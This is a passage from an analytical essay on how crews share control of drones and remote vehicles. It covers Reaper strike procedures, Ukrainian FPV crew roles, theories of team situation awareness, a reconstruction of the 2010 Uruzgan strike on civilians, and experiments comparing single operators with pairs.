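| Sensor operator | Video from infrared and daylight cameras, separate or merged | Point the cameras and guide weapons with a laser |
| Mission coordinator | Reports on terrain, weather and threats, and messages from the unit the crew is supporting | Pass information between the unit and the crew |
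| Intelligence analyst | The live video, at another site | Tell the crew what the pictures show |

Accounts of the mission coordinator differ. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe someone who oversees the whole mission and communicates with the pilot remotely. Clausen's article for the Air Force press office, *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities*, puts the coordinator in the control station with the other two and describes the job as liaison. Clausen's account fits better with the Air Force's statement that the pilot commands the mission.

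Thompson's *Cleared hot*, another article from the press office, describes how an attack comes about. It also covers the older Predator, which has since left service, so details may have changed. Most attacks by the wing it describes were on targets that came up during a mission, and they went roughly as follows.

1. The crew finds what it takes to be a valid target. The pilot tells a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs air attacks in support of ground troops. Sometimes the controller has the target first and calls the crew.
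2. The controller takes the matter to the commander of the ground force. A targeting specialist estimates the harm to civilians, and a military lawyer checks that the attack would be lawful.
3. If the commander is satisfied, he or she asks for approval from the first one-star general up the chain of command.
4. The controller confirms the target, gives the pilot the plan of attack and clears the crew to fire.
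5. The pilot briefs the sensor operator on how the attack will go, and they work through their checklists.
6. The pilot squeezes the trigger, and the sensor operator keeps a laser on the target to guide the missile.

This takes from a few minutes to several hours. When the air force plans an attack in advance, an operations centre does most of the checking beforehand.

Only the pilot and the sensor operator control the aircraft and its weapons. While the missile is in the air, the sensor operator has more influence over where it lands than the pilot who fired it. The coordinator, the analyst, the targeting specialist and the lawyer provide information. The general and the ground commander authorise the attack, and the controller passes their decision on. Their refusal is supposed to prevent an attack, but if they approve it, the pilot still has to squeeze the trigger. Van Diggelen and colleagues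 include the coordinator and the analyst in "the human team in control of the aircraft", although according to Clausen those two have no controls.

This division frees the pilot from operating the camera and from much of the conversation with the supported unit. Having less conversation may help a lot if, as the researchers who studied delivery-drone pilots claim, conversation adds more to workload than the number of aircraft does. But in Thompson's account, the pilot still reports the target, writes down the plan of attack and briefs the sensor operator. The pilot therefore handles the conversations closest to the attack and also has to fly.

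The Reaper's crews divide the work by time as well. A crew near the airfield handles take-off, hands the aircraft over by satellite to a mission crew in the United States, and takes it back for landing. This spares the mission crew two demanding phases of flight, but the U.S. Air Force's stated reasons are that the arrangement requires fewer people abroad and simplifies supply. Crews work in shifts to keep an aircraft over the area around the clock, which takes many people.

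That need for people led Lieutenant General Robert Otto, the Air Force's top intelligence officer, to suggest in 2015 that one person could manage both the aircraft and the sensors on some missions, given a redesigned control station. PRI, an American public radio organisation, reported that the Predator and Reaper programmes needed about 1,000 pilots and 1,000 sensor operators, and that the change could reduce the number of sensor operators needed by hundreds. Otto accepted that some missions might still need two people, and Richard Whittle, who wrote a history of the Predator, thought bombing might be one of them. The Air Force still lists a crew of two.

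Whittle also thought one person could probably shoot as accurately as two, because unintended deaths had usually come from wrong intelligence rather than poor aim. If so, civilians' safety may depend less on how the pilot and sensor operator divide their work than on the people who provide the intelligence.

### Small-drone crews in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews fly far smaller aircraft and divide the work differently. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a cheap quadcopter that usually carries an explosive charge into its target. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from a forward-facing camera. Whoever points the camera also steers the drone, so it would make little sense to assign those tasks to different people. The crews instead separate steering from navigation.

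Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes how this worked in a team he served with for six months in the Donbas. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, which kept costs down. The pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and on spoken instructions from a navigator, who usually saw the drone's video and pictures from other aircraft tracking the target.

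RSI Europe, a drone maker that also trains crews, describes an even sharper division. Its analyst Liudvikas Jaškūnas says that the pilot doesn't need to maintain situation awareness, because others in the team do that. The navigator leads the team, talks to the operations centre and guides the pilot with phrases such as "to the right of that tree". The pilot may never see the target. This leaves the pilot with little to do except fly, but makes the pilot depend almost entirely on the navigator and probably unable to tell if the navigator has picked the wrong tree.

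An explosives engineer prepares the charge, often in the open, which can make this the most dangerous job in the crew. If a second drone relays the radio signal, it needs its own pilot for the whole mission, and a crew that moves around needs a driver. RSI Europe says a smaller crew is possible in theory but works more slowly and makes more mistakes. The company gives no figures, and sells training for such crews.

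The names of the roles vary from unit to unit. A section commander in the Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* describes a basic crew of pilot, spotter and technician. In the K-2 unit, the crew member called the spotter arms the drone so that the pilot can concentrate on flying, according to Euromaidan Press' *New "spotter" specialists join Ukraine's drone combat teams after two-week training* (2025). In The New Republic's *Inside the Lives of Ukraine's Tired, Determined Drone Pilots*, a reconnaissance crew consists of a navigator, a pilot and a technician. Before the flight, the navigator unloads the drone and unrolls cables, the pilot sets up the computers and the technician puts up the antennas.

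Technical work is hard to separate completely from piloting. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a member of Ukraine's Typhoon unit says that FPV pilots need to be a bit like engineers, because they must be able to repair a drone that fails at their position. The unit also has engineers who modify drones, but they can't be at every position when something breaks.

Dividing work by level can waste the crew's effort, because higher command decides which targets to attack but the crew may know better whether an attack is possible. Jajcay's team declined some requests because of weather, faults or jamming. Of the sorties it flew, 43 per cent hit their target, but counting the declined requests as failures lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. At other times command insisted on a flight even though enemy jammers were almost certainly active. Enemy jamming brought down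 the drone in 31 per cent of the team's sorties. The section commander in the Kyiv Post wanted superiors who understand what weather and jamming do to drones.

Ukraine has turned some of this work into recognised military occupations. In *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, Molloy reports that Ukraine went from having no formal specialisation for drone operators to having separate ones for operating and supporting particular types of drone. One is called "UAV External Crew Members", according to Matlack and Gill (2026). Their paper, *Teaching the humans in the loop*, also reports that three large volunteer organisations have trained more than 250,000 people since 2022 in skills including piloting, engineering, navigation and mission planning.

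Matlack and Gill want European armed forces to learn from how Ukraine trains its crews, and to bring manufacturers and volunteer groups into the training. Their interviewees commonly estimated that up to 80 per cent of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. The interviewees were comparing the pilot with the equipment, not with the rest of the crew, so their estimate gives little guidance on how to divide the work and does not contradict RSI Europe, which wants the most experienced person to navigate.

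Some of this is already reaching NATO forces. RSI Europe says it is adapting lessons from drone training in the Lithuanian armed forces for other member states. Its trainees rotate through every role, which shows who is best at each and presumably helps them understand one another's work. Hill (2026), in *Nato must figure out how to command and exploit UAS teams*, reports that Martin Carr, founder of the company AVR, cites Ukraine's integration of drones as a model for NATO's drone teams.

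Copying Ukraine may not always be wise, however. Watling (2025) points out in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* that NATO is preparing its first-line troops to retake ground, whereas many Ukrainian units are organising later waves of troops to wear down an attacker. A crew that works well from a fixed position behind a defended line might be too large or too slow for an advance.

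Ukraine is also trying to use fewer people. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a unit called Lasar's Group assigns a single operator to a raid by five bomber drones because it is short of personnel. RSI Europe, by contrast, says six FPV drones need six full crews and a coordinator, at least until drones can work together as a swarm. Both could be right, since the two kinds of drone differ. But crew size evidently depends on how many people an army has as well as on how much work there is.

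### Advisers, vetoes and joint consent

Neither the FPV navigator nor the Reaper's analyst has any controls, but the navigator effectively steers the drone and the analyst doesn't. Van Diggelen and colleagues don't say how to distinguish controlling a machine from helping someone else control it, but their account of real-time control suggests a test. A person shares control if they act on current information, their decision changes what the machine does in time to matter, and no one else is free to ignore that decision.

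An adviser usually fails this test. The Typhoon member who spoke to Gosselin-Malo studies Russian jamming and tells pilots which radio frequencies still work. This advice may save the mission, but the pilots decide how to use it. The Reaper's analyst works with current pictures and may say during an attack that the figure by the wall is a child. This gives the crew less to look for and could change the outcome, but the crew still decides. The FPV navigator passes because the pilot can't see the target and has to follow the instructions or give up the attack. The analyst would also pass if the crew had orders to stop whenever the analyst reported a child.

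To share control, a supervisor with only a veto must be watching the current situation and able to stop the attack before the missile is beyond recall. A general who approved the attack an hour ago and then turned to other business has authorised it but doesn't share control of it, because the approval can't take account of anything that has changed since, such as a child walking into the courtyard. A general who stays on the line, watches the video and can still stop the crew does share control, but can't move the camera or choose another target. A veto also takes almost no work off the operator, who may not know whether the supervisor's silence means agreement or inattention.

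Two people who must both consent before firing share control of the weapon, since either can stop the attack. The rule is meant to prevent mistakes. If each would wrongly approve one unlawful attack in ten, and their errors were independent, both would approve only one in a hundred, although people who watch the same video will often make the same mistake. The rule also blocks some lawful attacks. If each wrongly refuses one in ten, again independently, only 81 in a hundred go ahead, and the troops in the street may be harmed because the others were blocked.

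Joint consent shares control between two people, but it doesn't lighten the first operator's load either if both have to examine everything that bears on the decision. An adviser can lighten that load without sharing control. Two people who must both consent could save work by dividing the questions, so that one confirms that the targets are gunmen and the other that no civilians are present, but each would then be consenting to an attack they only partly understood.

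## Can a team know what no single member knows?

When two people divide the questions about an attack between them, each has only part of the answer. This is consistent with the case for team control, whose fourth premise is that a team can have awareness that no member has alone.

Suppose three operators share control of an armed drone that is following a pickup truck. One saw the truck stop for the passengers to pray. Another saw children among them. The third, who can fire the missile, hears someone calling fighters together in hostile radio traffic. Together, these facts suggest that the passengers may be civilians and that the voices on the radio may belong to other people. Whether the team knows this depends on what it means for a team to be aware of something, which researchers still dispute.

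### Three accounts of a team's awareness

In Endsley's account, a team is aware to the extent that each member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. The operator who can fire needs to know about the children, while an operator who only watches the fuel does not. This team is therefore not fully aware, even though another member knows about them.

Shared awareness is the understanding of the situation that team members have in common. According to *State-of-Science*, a review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, the psychologist Eduardo Salas and others equated team awareness with this common understanding in 1995. The three operators need some overlap, if only to be sure they are all talking about the same truck, but sharing everything would undo the benefit of dividing the work.

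Distributed awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a fire crew. A hand-held gas analyser measures toxic gas, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the display, realises that the gas is dangerous and pauses in the doorway. The incident commander never sees the reading, but sees the pause, concludes that the crew is at risk and orders everyone back to the vehicles.

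The theory makes six claims about such systems. Both people and equipment can hold awareness. Members see the same scene differently, and their goals determine how much their awareness overlaps. They can communicate without words, as the firefighter did. Awareness holds a loosely connected system together, and one member can make up for a gap in another's awareness.

Members may therefore have very different pictures of the situation, as long as the pictures are compatible. Stanton and colleagues don't even want members to share everything, because members have different jobs. Later work calls each exchange between members a transaction. The receiver usually turns the information into something else, as the commander turned a pause into an order to retreat. The 2006 paper also suggests that members can know who knows what, so each can find a missing fact when they need it.

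Let *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ be the facts that each of the three drone operators knows, and *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃ the facts that each one's job requires. On Endsley's account, the test is whether every *K* contains the matching *R*. Shared awareness is whatever *K*₁, *K*₂ and *K*₃ have in common. The crudest version of distributed awareness pools all three, and the test is whether the pool contains everything the mission requires. Here the pool includes the information about the children, but *K*₃, the knowledge of the operator who can fire, does not.

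Stanton and colleagues seem to require more than a pool of knowledge. They define distributed awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", so a fact presumably counts only if somebody is using it. Their fire crew meets this standard easily, because a gas warning has one meaning and everybody agrees what to do about it. A child beside a truck is much more open to interpretation.

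The researchers applied their ideas to a simulator of the operations room of a Type 23 frigate, a British warship. Some of the crew identify possible targets, two warfare officers judge the threats and assign weapons, and the captain oversees the room. The officer of the watch keeps a lookout from the bridge and can overrule a manoeuvre the operations room orders if it looks dangerous. This officer can see things that the operations room can't, and can act on them without first persuading anyone there.

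### The dispute with Endsley

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, Endsley attributes the criticisms of her model to misunderstandings. One criticism is that the model is linear, with its three levels following in a fixed order. Stanton and colleagues still find it somewhat linear in their review, though they accept that mainstream models allow for the influence of expectations. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agrees with Endsley that the criticisms come from misunderstandings.

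The review also questions whether researchers should judge awareness against a single objective truth. Experts often have a simpler picture of a situation than novices do, so omitting details may be a sign of skill. This is a reasonable warning against measuring awareness by counting remembered details. It matters less for the truck, because the presence of children is a matter of fact and omitting them would not be a sign of skill.

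The most controversial claim is that equipment can be aware, which Endsley disputes. A gas analyser has a reading but does not understand that gas kills people. Stanton and colleagues had already qualified the claim in 2006, when they wrote that devices have awareness at least in the sense of holding relevant information, a much weaker claim that hardly anyone would deny.

Their better reply is that people's awareness often can't be explained without the equipment. They cite the crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not know why. Someone who studied only the pilots' minds would miss that the trouble began with the tubes. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) argues more strongly that systems lose situation awareness and people don't. That goes too far for the control of weapons, because a system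 can only hold fire if some person or device in it does so.

The two sides would also measure different things. Endsley would pause a simulation and question each operator about what their own job requires them to know. This would show immediately that the third operator doesn't know about the children, but not why. To measure shared awareness, researchers can ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers, though people can agree and all be wrong. Stanton and colleagues record conversations and gestures, interview people afterwards, and draw networks of who talks to whom and which information each task uses. Such a network could show that nobody ever told the third operator about the children. But researchers can't tell from the network whether a report is true unless they also check it against the facts.

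In their review, Stanton, Salas and colleagues recommend choosing the model that fits the problem. For controlling a weapon, that probably means using both. Endsley's method can test whether the person who fires knows enough, and the networks can show where the missing information stopped.

Some evidence links distributed awareness to better performance. In experiments with teams doing command-and-control tasks, *Distributed Situation Awareness* (Sørensen, 2012) found that distributed awareness correlated strongly with good performance and moderately and negatively with poor performance. In a series of case studies, the more effective teams also communicated a great deal and had a different pattern of transactions from the less effective ones.

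However, the link between awareness and performance seemed to depend on how a team was organised. Good organisation may therefore produce both, in which case awareness would be more a result of good organisation than a cause of good performance. Sørensen assessed distributed awareness through communications analysis and interviews, and inferring what a team knows from what its members say may make a talkative team look more aware than it is. The results support the idea that good teams share information well, but they don't show that a team can safely leave an important fact with one member.

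### From three facts to one conclusion

Logicians say that a group has distributed knowledge of something if it follows from everything the members know together, even if no single member knows it. In that sense, the three operators already know that the passengers may be civilians, but they can't act on this until one of them draws that conclusion.

To illustrate what is missing with invented numbers, suppose the truck was originally as likely to carry civilians as fighters. Both groups pray, so the prayer doesn't change the odds. Suppose also that children are ten times as likely to appear with civilians as with fighters, and that such radio traffic is three times as likely if the truck carries fighters. An operator who knows only about the prayer should put the chance of civilians at 50 per cent, the one who saw the children at 91 per cent, and the one listening to the radio at 25 per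 cent.

If one person has all three facts, and the facts are independent of one another, the odds of civilians are 10 × 1/3, or 10 to 3, which is a 77 per cent chance. No operator had that figure, and averaging their three opinions would give only 55 per cent. To reach 77 per cent, the operators have to exchange their evidence as well as their verdicts.

Operators also have to pass the evidence on without weakening it. Suppose that "children" becomes "possible teenagers" by the time the report reaches the third operator, and that possible teenagers are only one and a half times as likely to appear with civilians as with fighters. The odds become 1.5 × 1/3, or 1 to 2, and the chance of civilians drops to 33 per cent. That is still a large chance of killing a family, but the operator now thinks the passengers are probably fighters, even though nobody has lied.

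So the team needs someone who gets all three reports in a form that preserves what the observer saw. That person also has to ask the right questions. If they ask only whether the passengers are armed, children and prayers will seem irrelevant. Someone should also ask whether the radio voices come from the truck at all, because none of the three operators knows. The conclusion then has to reach the person who can fire, or someone who can stop the attack, before launch.

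### Who was watching in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Afghanistan that US forces had been watching for hours. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reports that no other operation involving an armed drone is publicly documented in such detail. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation for the US Army filled more than 2,000 pages. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory published by Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the events from that file. However, the military has not released the drone's video, and the public record lacks much of the text chat and any interview with the person who controlled the camera.

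At about three in the morning, a US Special Forces team landed with 30 Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The village was deserted, but they intercepted radio calls for fighters to prepare an attack. An AC-130 gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards them. The gunship's crew could not tell whether the vehicles were hostile. The gunship soon had to leave because it was low on fuel, so a Predator drone took over the surveillance.

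The passengers included students, shopkeepers, men looking for work in Iran, and people on their way to medical appointments. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had persecuted, and Holder writes that they were travelling together and in the dark for safety. A group of vehicles moving at night looked suspicious to the people watching.

The commander in Khod could not see the vehicles. A joint terminal attack controller beside him spoke by radio to the Predator's crew in Nevada. The crew consisted of a pilot, a sensor operator and an intelligence coordinator. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw to the coordinator in a chat window. Huffington Post's *Kill Chain* describes the controller as the ground force's only link with the crew, and the crew as the ground force's only link with the analysts.

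The analysts could also write to a Special Forces command post in Kandahar, which had the video on a large screen. Another command post at Bagram, above Kandahar in the chain of command, also had the video. Two Kiowa helicopters that joined the operation later had radio but no video.

This was a much looser team than the crew of a single drone because so many people were involved. But it is a good test of the premise because the people who could see the vehicles were in different places from the person who decided whether to attack.

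### How the reports of children grew weaker

At 5:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, according to Geographical Imaginations. The sensor operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. A minute later the analysts added that the child was helping the men load the vehicle, and the pilot took this to mean the child was guilty. The sensor operator conceded that it might be a teenager. The pilot complained that the analysts should have said "possible child", and asked why they were quicker to report children than rifles.

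The analysts then reported two children, which the pilot passed on to the controller as two "possible children". The analysts saw a man help a child into the back of a vehicle, but the crew thought it was a struggle. Without asking the analysts, the pilot took this sign of civilians as further evidence of hostility and told the controller that the men might be using human shields.

Two hours later the pilot gave the controller a new count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) recounts that the controller asked whether the possible children were teenagers or toddlers. The crew again answered without consulting the analysts, and the pilot settled on "early teens". The analysts did not object and revised their count to a single adolescent. The controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon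 was just as dangerous, although nobody had reported seeing the adolescent with a weapon.

Each change was small, and some of the doubt that weakened the reports of children was genuine, since the video was poor and the analysts themselves became less sure. But doubts about evidence of a threat tended to disappear. The commander in Khod had asked for aircraft as a precaution, and by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become a report of troops already in contact with the enemy. One of the helicopter crews then reported trucks with "heavy weapons". The Predator's crew had looked for such weapons and never found them, but this uncertainty hardly slowed the helicopters down.

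Everyone on a team can know the same fact and still misinterpret it. At about 6:15 the passengers stopped for the normal dawn prayer. The sensor operator took it as typical of the Taliban, and the coordinator predicted that the passengers were about to do something "nefarious". The analysts might have corrected them, but the lead analyst also found the prayer very suspicious, because she had been taught in training that fighters pray before an attack.

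### More people, but no correction

The analysts' unit in Florida realised early on that the job was too big for a normal crew, so its operations commander took the unusual step of doubling the number of people in every position. The extra analysts could follow more passengers at once, but they were all watching the same narrow picture from one camera. They also had no new way to reach the commander in Khod.

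The limits of this became clear at about 6:50, when two fighter jets flew overhead and the vehicles turned west instead of continuing south towards the village. The controller thought they were either trying to get round the side of his force or avoiding a fight. At 7:10 the lead analyst checked a digital map and wrote that they seemed to be leaving the area. The coordinator replied that it was too soon to tell. The analyst wrote back that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", meaning the Americans and their Afghan partners.

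Nobody told Khod that the analysts thought the vehicles might have given up and turned back. The coordinator later mentioned this possibility to the rest of the crew, but didn't say that it came from the analysts. The pilot explained afterwards that treating a flanking movement as possible was the cautious choice because it protected the troops. But it also put the passengers at greater risk, and they might have been civilians.

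The analyst did not know that her message had gone no further, so she lacked the knowledge of who knows what that Stanton and colleagues recommend. She could also write to Kandahar, but if she thought the commander had her assessment, she had no particular reason to look for another route.

At Kandahar, the officer in charge of the night shift had been in the job for three weeks, and all three of his senior colleagues were asleep. He watched the video and acknowledged reports but did not wake anyone. A more experienced officer took over in the morning and fetched a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after eight.

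Cowan nearly reached the conclusion the team needed. He asked how far the vehicles were from the troops and learned that the distance was 12.8 kilometres and growing. He saw no hostile intent in the video, and he gave the rifles little weight because so many people in Afghanistan had them. He also reasoned that if analysts could recognise a child in such a poor picture, the child must be quite young. The crew in Nevada had doubted that there were any children because the picture was so poor.

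Cowan advised against an attack, although he later muddled his position by telling investigators that the vehicles had always met the definition of an imminent threat. His commander agreed to a plan to use other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The commander in Khod knew nothing about the advice or the plan. To tell him, staff in Kandahar would have had to write to the crew in Nevada, who would have radioed the controller, and the commander would then have had to switch on a satellite phone.

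By about 8:20, people watching the same three vehicles had reached very different conclusions.

| Who | What they had to go on | What they thought the vehicles were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts in Florida | Video and a digital map | Leaving the area |
| Predator crew in Nevada | Video, and chat with the analysts | Perhaps about to turn towards Khod |
| Commander and controller in Khod | Radio reports, intercepted calls and what Afghan troops told them | Completing an encirclement |
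| Command post in Kandahar | Video, maps and legal advice | Moving away, with time to stop and search them |
| Colonel at Bagram | Video | Heading straight for Khod |

The colonel at Bagram, Gus Benton, had not looked at a map and had missed a symbol on the video that showed the direction of travel. He telephoned Kandahar to urge an attack. Meanwhile, the commander in Khod had heard that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign that a battle was coming. New intercepts suggested that two groups of fighters were trying to meet, and the controller suspected that one of them was in the vehicles but had no way to check.

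The commander later told investigators he had informed Kandahar that he was about to let the helicopters attack. The surviving records do not confirm this, and the officer on duty there insisted that he would have stopped the attack. The helicopters fired at 8:46. One of McHale's investigators estimated that the vehicles were by then about 15 kilometres from Khod, roughly ten kilometres farther away than when the Americans first saw them. Holder gives the distance as 21 kilometres.

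The survivors did not run or fight. Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes the Predator's crew asking six minutes later whether some of them were wearing burqas, and the pilot objecting that everyone had been identified as male. The crew saw the first children within 25 minutes. The helicopter crews had stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*.

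The military's announcement, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Holder reports that village elders named 23 dead, while US investigators identified 15 or 16. The Army made 23 compensation payments for people killed.

### What McHale found

McHale concluded that the commander in Khod did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were or where they were going. He blamed the Predator's crew for "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting, and for ignoring or playing down information that the vehicles were not an attacking force. One of his investigators counted 13 places where the crew had altered the analysts' assessments. McHale attributed this to a desire to use force.

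McHale also faulted the command posts, which had failed to analyse the situation or give the commander any evidence that the vehicles were harmless. The commander had waited for hours before attacking, but the people who could have used that time to correct the mistake did not. McHale found that the commander was also overloaded, a problem that a team is supposed to relieve. The commander was trying to follow vehicles he couldn't see while his troops searched the village and detained 70 men in two hours.

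The Predator crew's squadron commander thought this was unfair. He argued that the crew had voiced their scepticism only among themselves, and that the controller had wanted to attack before they did. The Air Force's investigation also found that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting positions and leaving the ground commander to interpret them. But the pilot's reports of "possible children" and human shields make it hard to accept that the crew's attitude never reached Khod. And the ground commander could hardly weigh the analysts' interpretation if nobody had given it to him. Still, Geographical Imaginations is probably right that both sides had a point, because others had begun to tell a story about an attack before the crew joined in.

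Holder's explanation has less to do with communication. He argues that the people involved wanted a strike that would satisfy the rules, so they looked for weapons, men of fighting age and threatening movements, and never seriously asked whether the passengers were fighters. This fits the crew's conversations well and explains why they could read the analysts' messages without changing their minds. It fits Cowan less well. He was in Kandahar, where he asked better questions and used the rules to argue against the attack, so concern with the rules didn't have to produce the wrong answer.

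### Was the condition met?

Van Diggelen and colleagues treat distributed awareness as necessary for shared control. The Uruzgan case can't refute that, because the team lost control of what it was doing, and a counterexample would need a team that kept control without such awareness. The case could only show that distributed awareness is not sufficient, and whether it does depends on the definition of distributed awareness.

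In a weak sense, a team is aware of anything its members know between them. In that sense, this team had most of the information it needed. Analysts had seen children, people in both Florida and Kandahar could see that the vehicles were moving away, and a lawyer had concluded that there were no grounds for an attack. The helicopters fired anyway, so this kind of awareness does not give a team control.

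Under Stanton and colleagues' definition, the condition was not met. They allow members to have different pictures only if the pictures are compatible. The analysts believed the vehicles were leaving the area, while Benton believed they were heading straight for Khod, and these could not both be true. The analysts' knowledge was also not active in the decision to fire, because the commander did not have it. This seems the better reading of the case, and it is the only one that makes the condition useful.

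If researchers call a team's pictures of a situation incompatible only after the team has killed the wrong people, the theory can never be proved wrong and can't help anyone beforehand. In Uruzgan, though, a simple check would have revealed the mismatch in time. At 8:20, someone could have asked each group which way the vehicles were going, how far away they were and whether there were children in them. The answers about direction alone would have justified waiting.

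Better communication might not have saved the passengers. The commander and the controller knew about an adolescent and thought that boys of that age could fight. The crew in Nevada had the video and the analysts' messages, but believed they were watching the Taliban. A lone operator with the same assumptions would probably have made the same mistake, with nobody there to disagree. The larger team did produce disagreement, which is an argument in its favour, but the people who disagreed had no way to delay the attack.

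The fourth premise therefore needs narrower wording. A team can hold awareness that no member holds alone, but a fact that would rule out an attack has to reach the person who can fire or be known to someone who can stop the attack. The officer of the watch on a frigate can stop a dangerous turn, whereas the analysts in Florida could only type another message.

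## Experiments comparing one operator with a team

The team in Uruzgan had most of the facts it needed and still attacked the wrong people. The incident doesn't show whether a smaller crew would have done better, because it can't be repeated with a single operator in charge. Experiments can compare one operator with a team, though with much lower stakes. They mainly bear on the fifth premise of the argument for team control, that a team can act on its awareness in time.

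### One vehicle with one or two operators

The most direct comparison is a University of Toronto study, *The Impact of Single-Operator Versus Team Tele-Operation of a Search Vehicle* (Matheson, Donmez and colleagues, 2013). It used a simulator of a remote-controlled land vehicle that checks crime scenes for chemical, radioactive and other hazards before people go in. The real vehicle has a crew of two, a driver and a sensor operator, and the study examined whether one person could do both jobs.

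Eight students worked alone and 16 worked in pairs. A laptop showed the view from the vehicle's front camera, and the arrow keys steered. A second monitor showed a map and the sensor readings, which the operator controlled with a mouse. Students working alone did every task, while in the pairs one person drove and the other ran the sensors, chose the route and told the driver where to go. After 15 minutes of training and a practice mission, everyone searched a tunnel network for one source of noxious gas and a school, which had far more obstacles, for three radioactive sources.

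| | Pairs compared with lone operators |
|---|---|
| Time to finish | Shorter in both places |
| Collisions | No significant difference |
| Errors in following instructions | No significant difference |
| Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire | No significant difference |
| Glances from one screen to the other | About half as many in the school, no significant difference in the tunnels |
| Rating of how usable the system was | Higher |

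The gain in speed was large. Judging from the published test statistics, the pairs' average time was about 1.4 standard deviations shorter in the tunnels and 1.7 in the school, and chance would rarely produce such differences (p = 0.02 and p = 0.004). This is good support for the fifth premise in a simple case, because the pairs were faster even though they had to spend time talking. Matheson and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Glynn and Henning in which pairs beat individuals at a task that involved only steering. Those pairs also did less collision damage. In Toronto, collisions could hardly be reduced because the median number was one.

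A pair also requires twice as many people, so it uses fewer person-minutes than a lone operator only if it finishes in less than half the time. The researchers published the times as plots without figures, so an exact comparison isn't possible. But suppose a lone operator took 20 minutes and a pair took 14. The pair would finish six minutes sooner but use 28 person-minutes instead of 20. That could be worthwhile if gas is leaking, but may not be if the second person could have been searching another building.

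### Faster but no less busy

The Toronto pairs were faster than the people who worked alone, but they reported no less mental demand, time pressure, effort or frustration. Matheson and colleagues conclude that lower perceived workload probably doesn't explain the difference in speed, although lowering each operator's workload is how a team is supposed to help.

With so few participants, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of more than one standard deviation, so it might have missed a moderate reduction in workload. The participants also set their own pace and were instructed to be quick, so those who had help may have used it to finish sooner rather than to work less hard.

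To see how this might work, let *W* be the amount of work in the mission and *K* the extra work that coordination gives each member of a pair. Treat workload as the rate at which a person gets through work. A lone operator's rate is *W*/*T*₁, and each member of a pair has a rate of (*W*/2 + *K*)/*T*₂. If everyone works as hard as they comfortably can, the two rates are equal, and therefore

*T*₂/*T*₁ = 1/2 + *K*/*W*.

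If no coordination were needed, a pair would take half as long as one person. If *K* is a fifth of *W*, the pair takes 70 per cent as long, as in the invented example above. In both cases, neither operator reports a lower workload, because the pair has used all the relief from sharing the work to finish sooner.

An operator watching gunmen in a courtyard can't make this trade, because the gunmen set the pace. In that situation, a second person's help should reduce workload or shorten waits. The Toronto result is therefore compatible with the claim that teams relieve overloaded operators, but does not support it.

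Dividing the work may have helped people mainly by letting them keep their eyes on one thing. In the school, a lone operator glanced between screens about twice as often as both members of a pair combined, and so about four times as often as each member. Pairs that did this more also took longer. If this explanation is right, a better display might give a lone operator some of the same benefit. Matheson and colleagues suggest that extra training might too, because the pairs gave higher ratings on the usability questionnaire, which covers complexity and ease of learning.

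### Two people for one rescue robot

Rescue teams commonly assign at least two people to each remote-controlled robot. At the World Trade Center in 2001, robots spent an average of only six or seven minutes in the rubble at a time. During a later disaster drill, five operators left their robots standing still for about half the time and turned to teammates when they had trouble interpreting the camera images.

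*Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) summarises a larger study of 28 robot operators. Those who talked more with their teammates about the task were rated higher for situation awareness and found the victim more often. The researchers think that conversation helps operators picture where the robot is and how the search is progressing, and they recommend measuring the team's performance as well as the individual's.

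This finding comes from comparing talkative operators with quiet ones, not pairs with people working alone. An operator who understands the scene also has more to talk about, so good awareness might lead to the conversation. A rescue robot often trails a cable that someone has to handle while the operator steers, so the rule of two people per robot comes partly from the equipment. That reason doesn't apply to a drone.

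### Pairs who never met

In *Group Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation*, Nguyen, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined whether two people can make better decisions than one. They recruited 100 people online and analysed the results of 80, excluding those who did badly or gave almost the same confidence rating every time. On each of 100 trials, a participant steered two identical-looking simulated robots through a narrow gap, with six seconds for each. One robot responded after 50 milliseconds and the other after 70 to 150. The participant then chose which robot seemed more responsive and rated their confidence from one to four.

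The researchers paired the participants on a computer afterwards, which gave 3,160 possible pairs, but the participants never worked together. The analysis used trials in which both members of a pair had faced the same delays but chose different robots, so one of them had to be right. Taking the more confident member's answer gave the correct robot more often than always taking the answer of the member with the better record.

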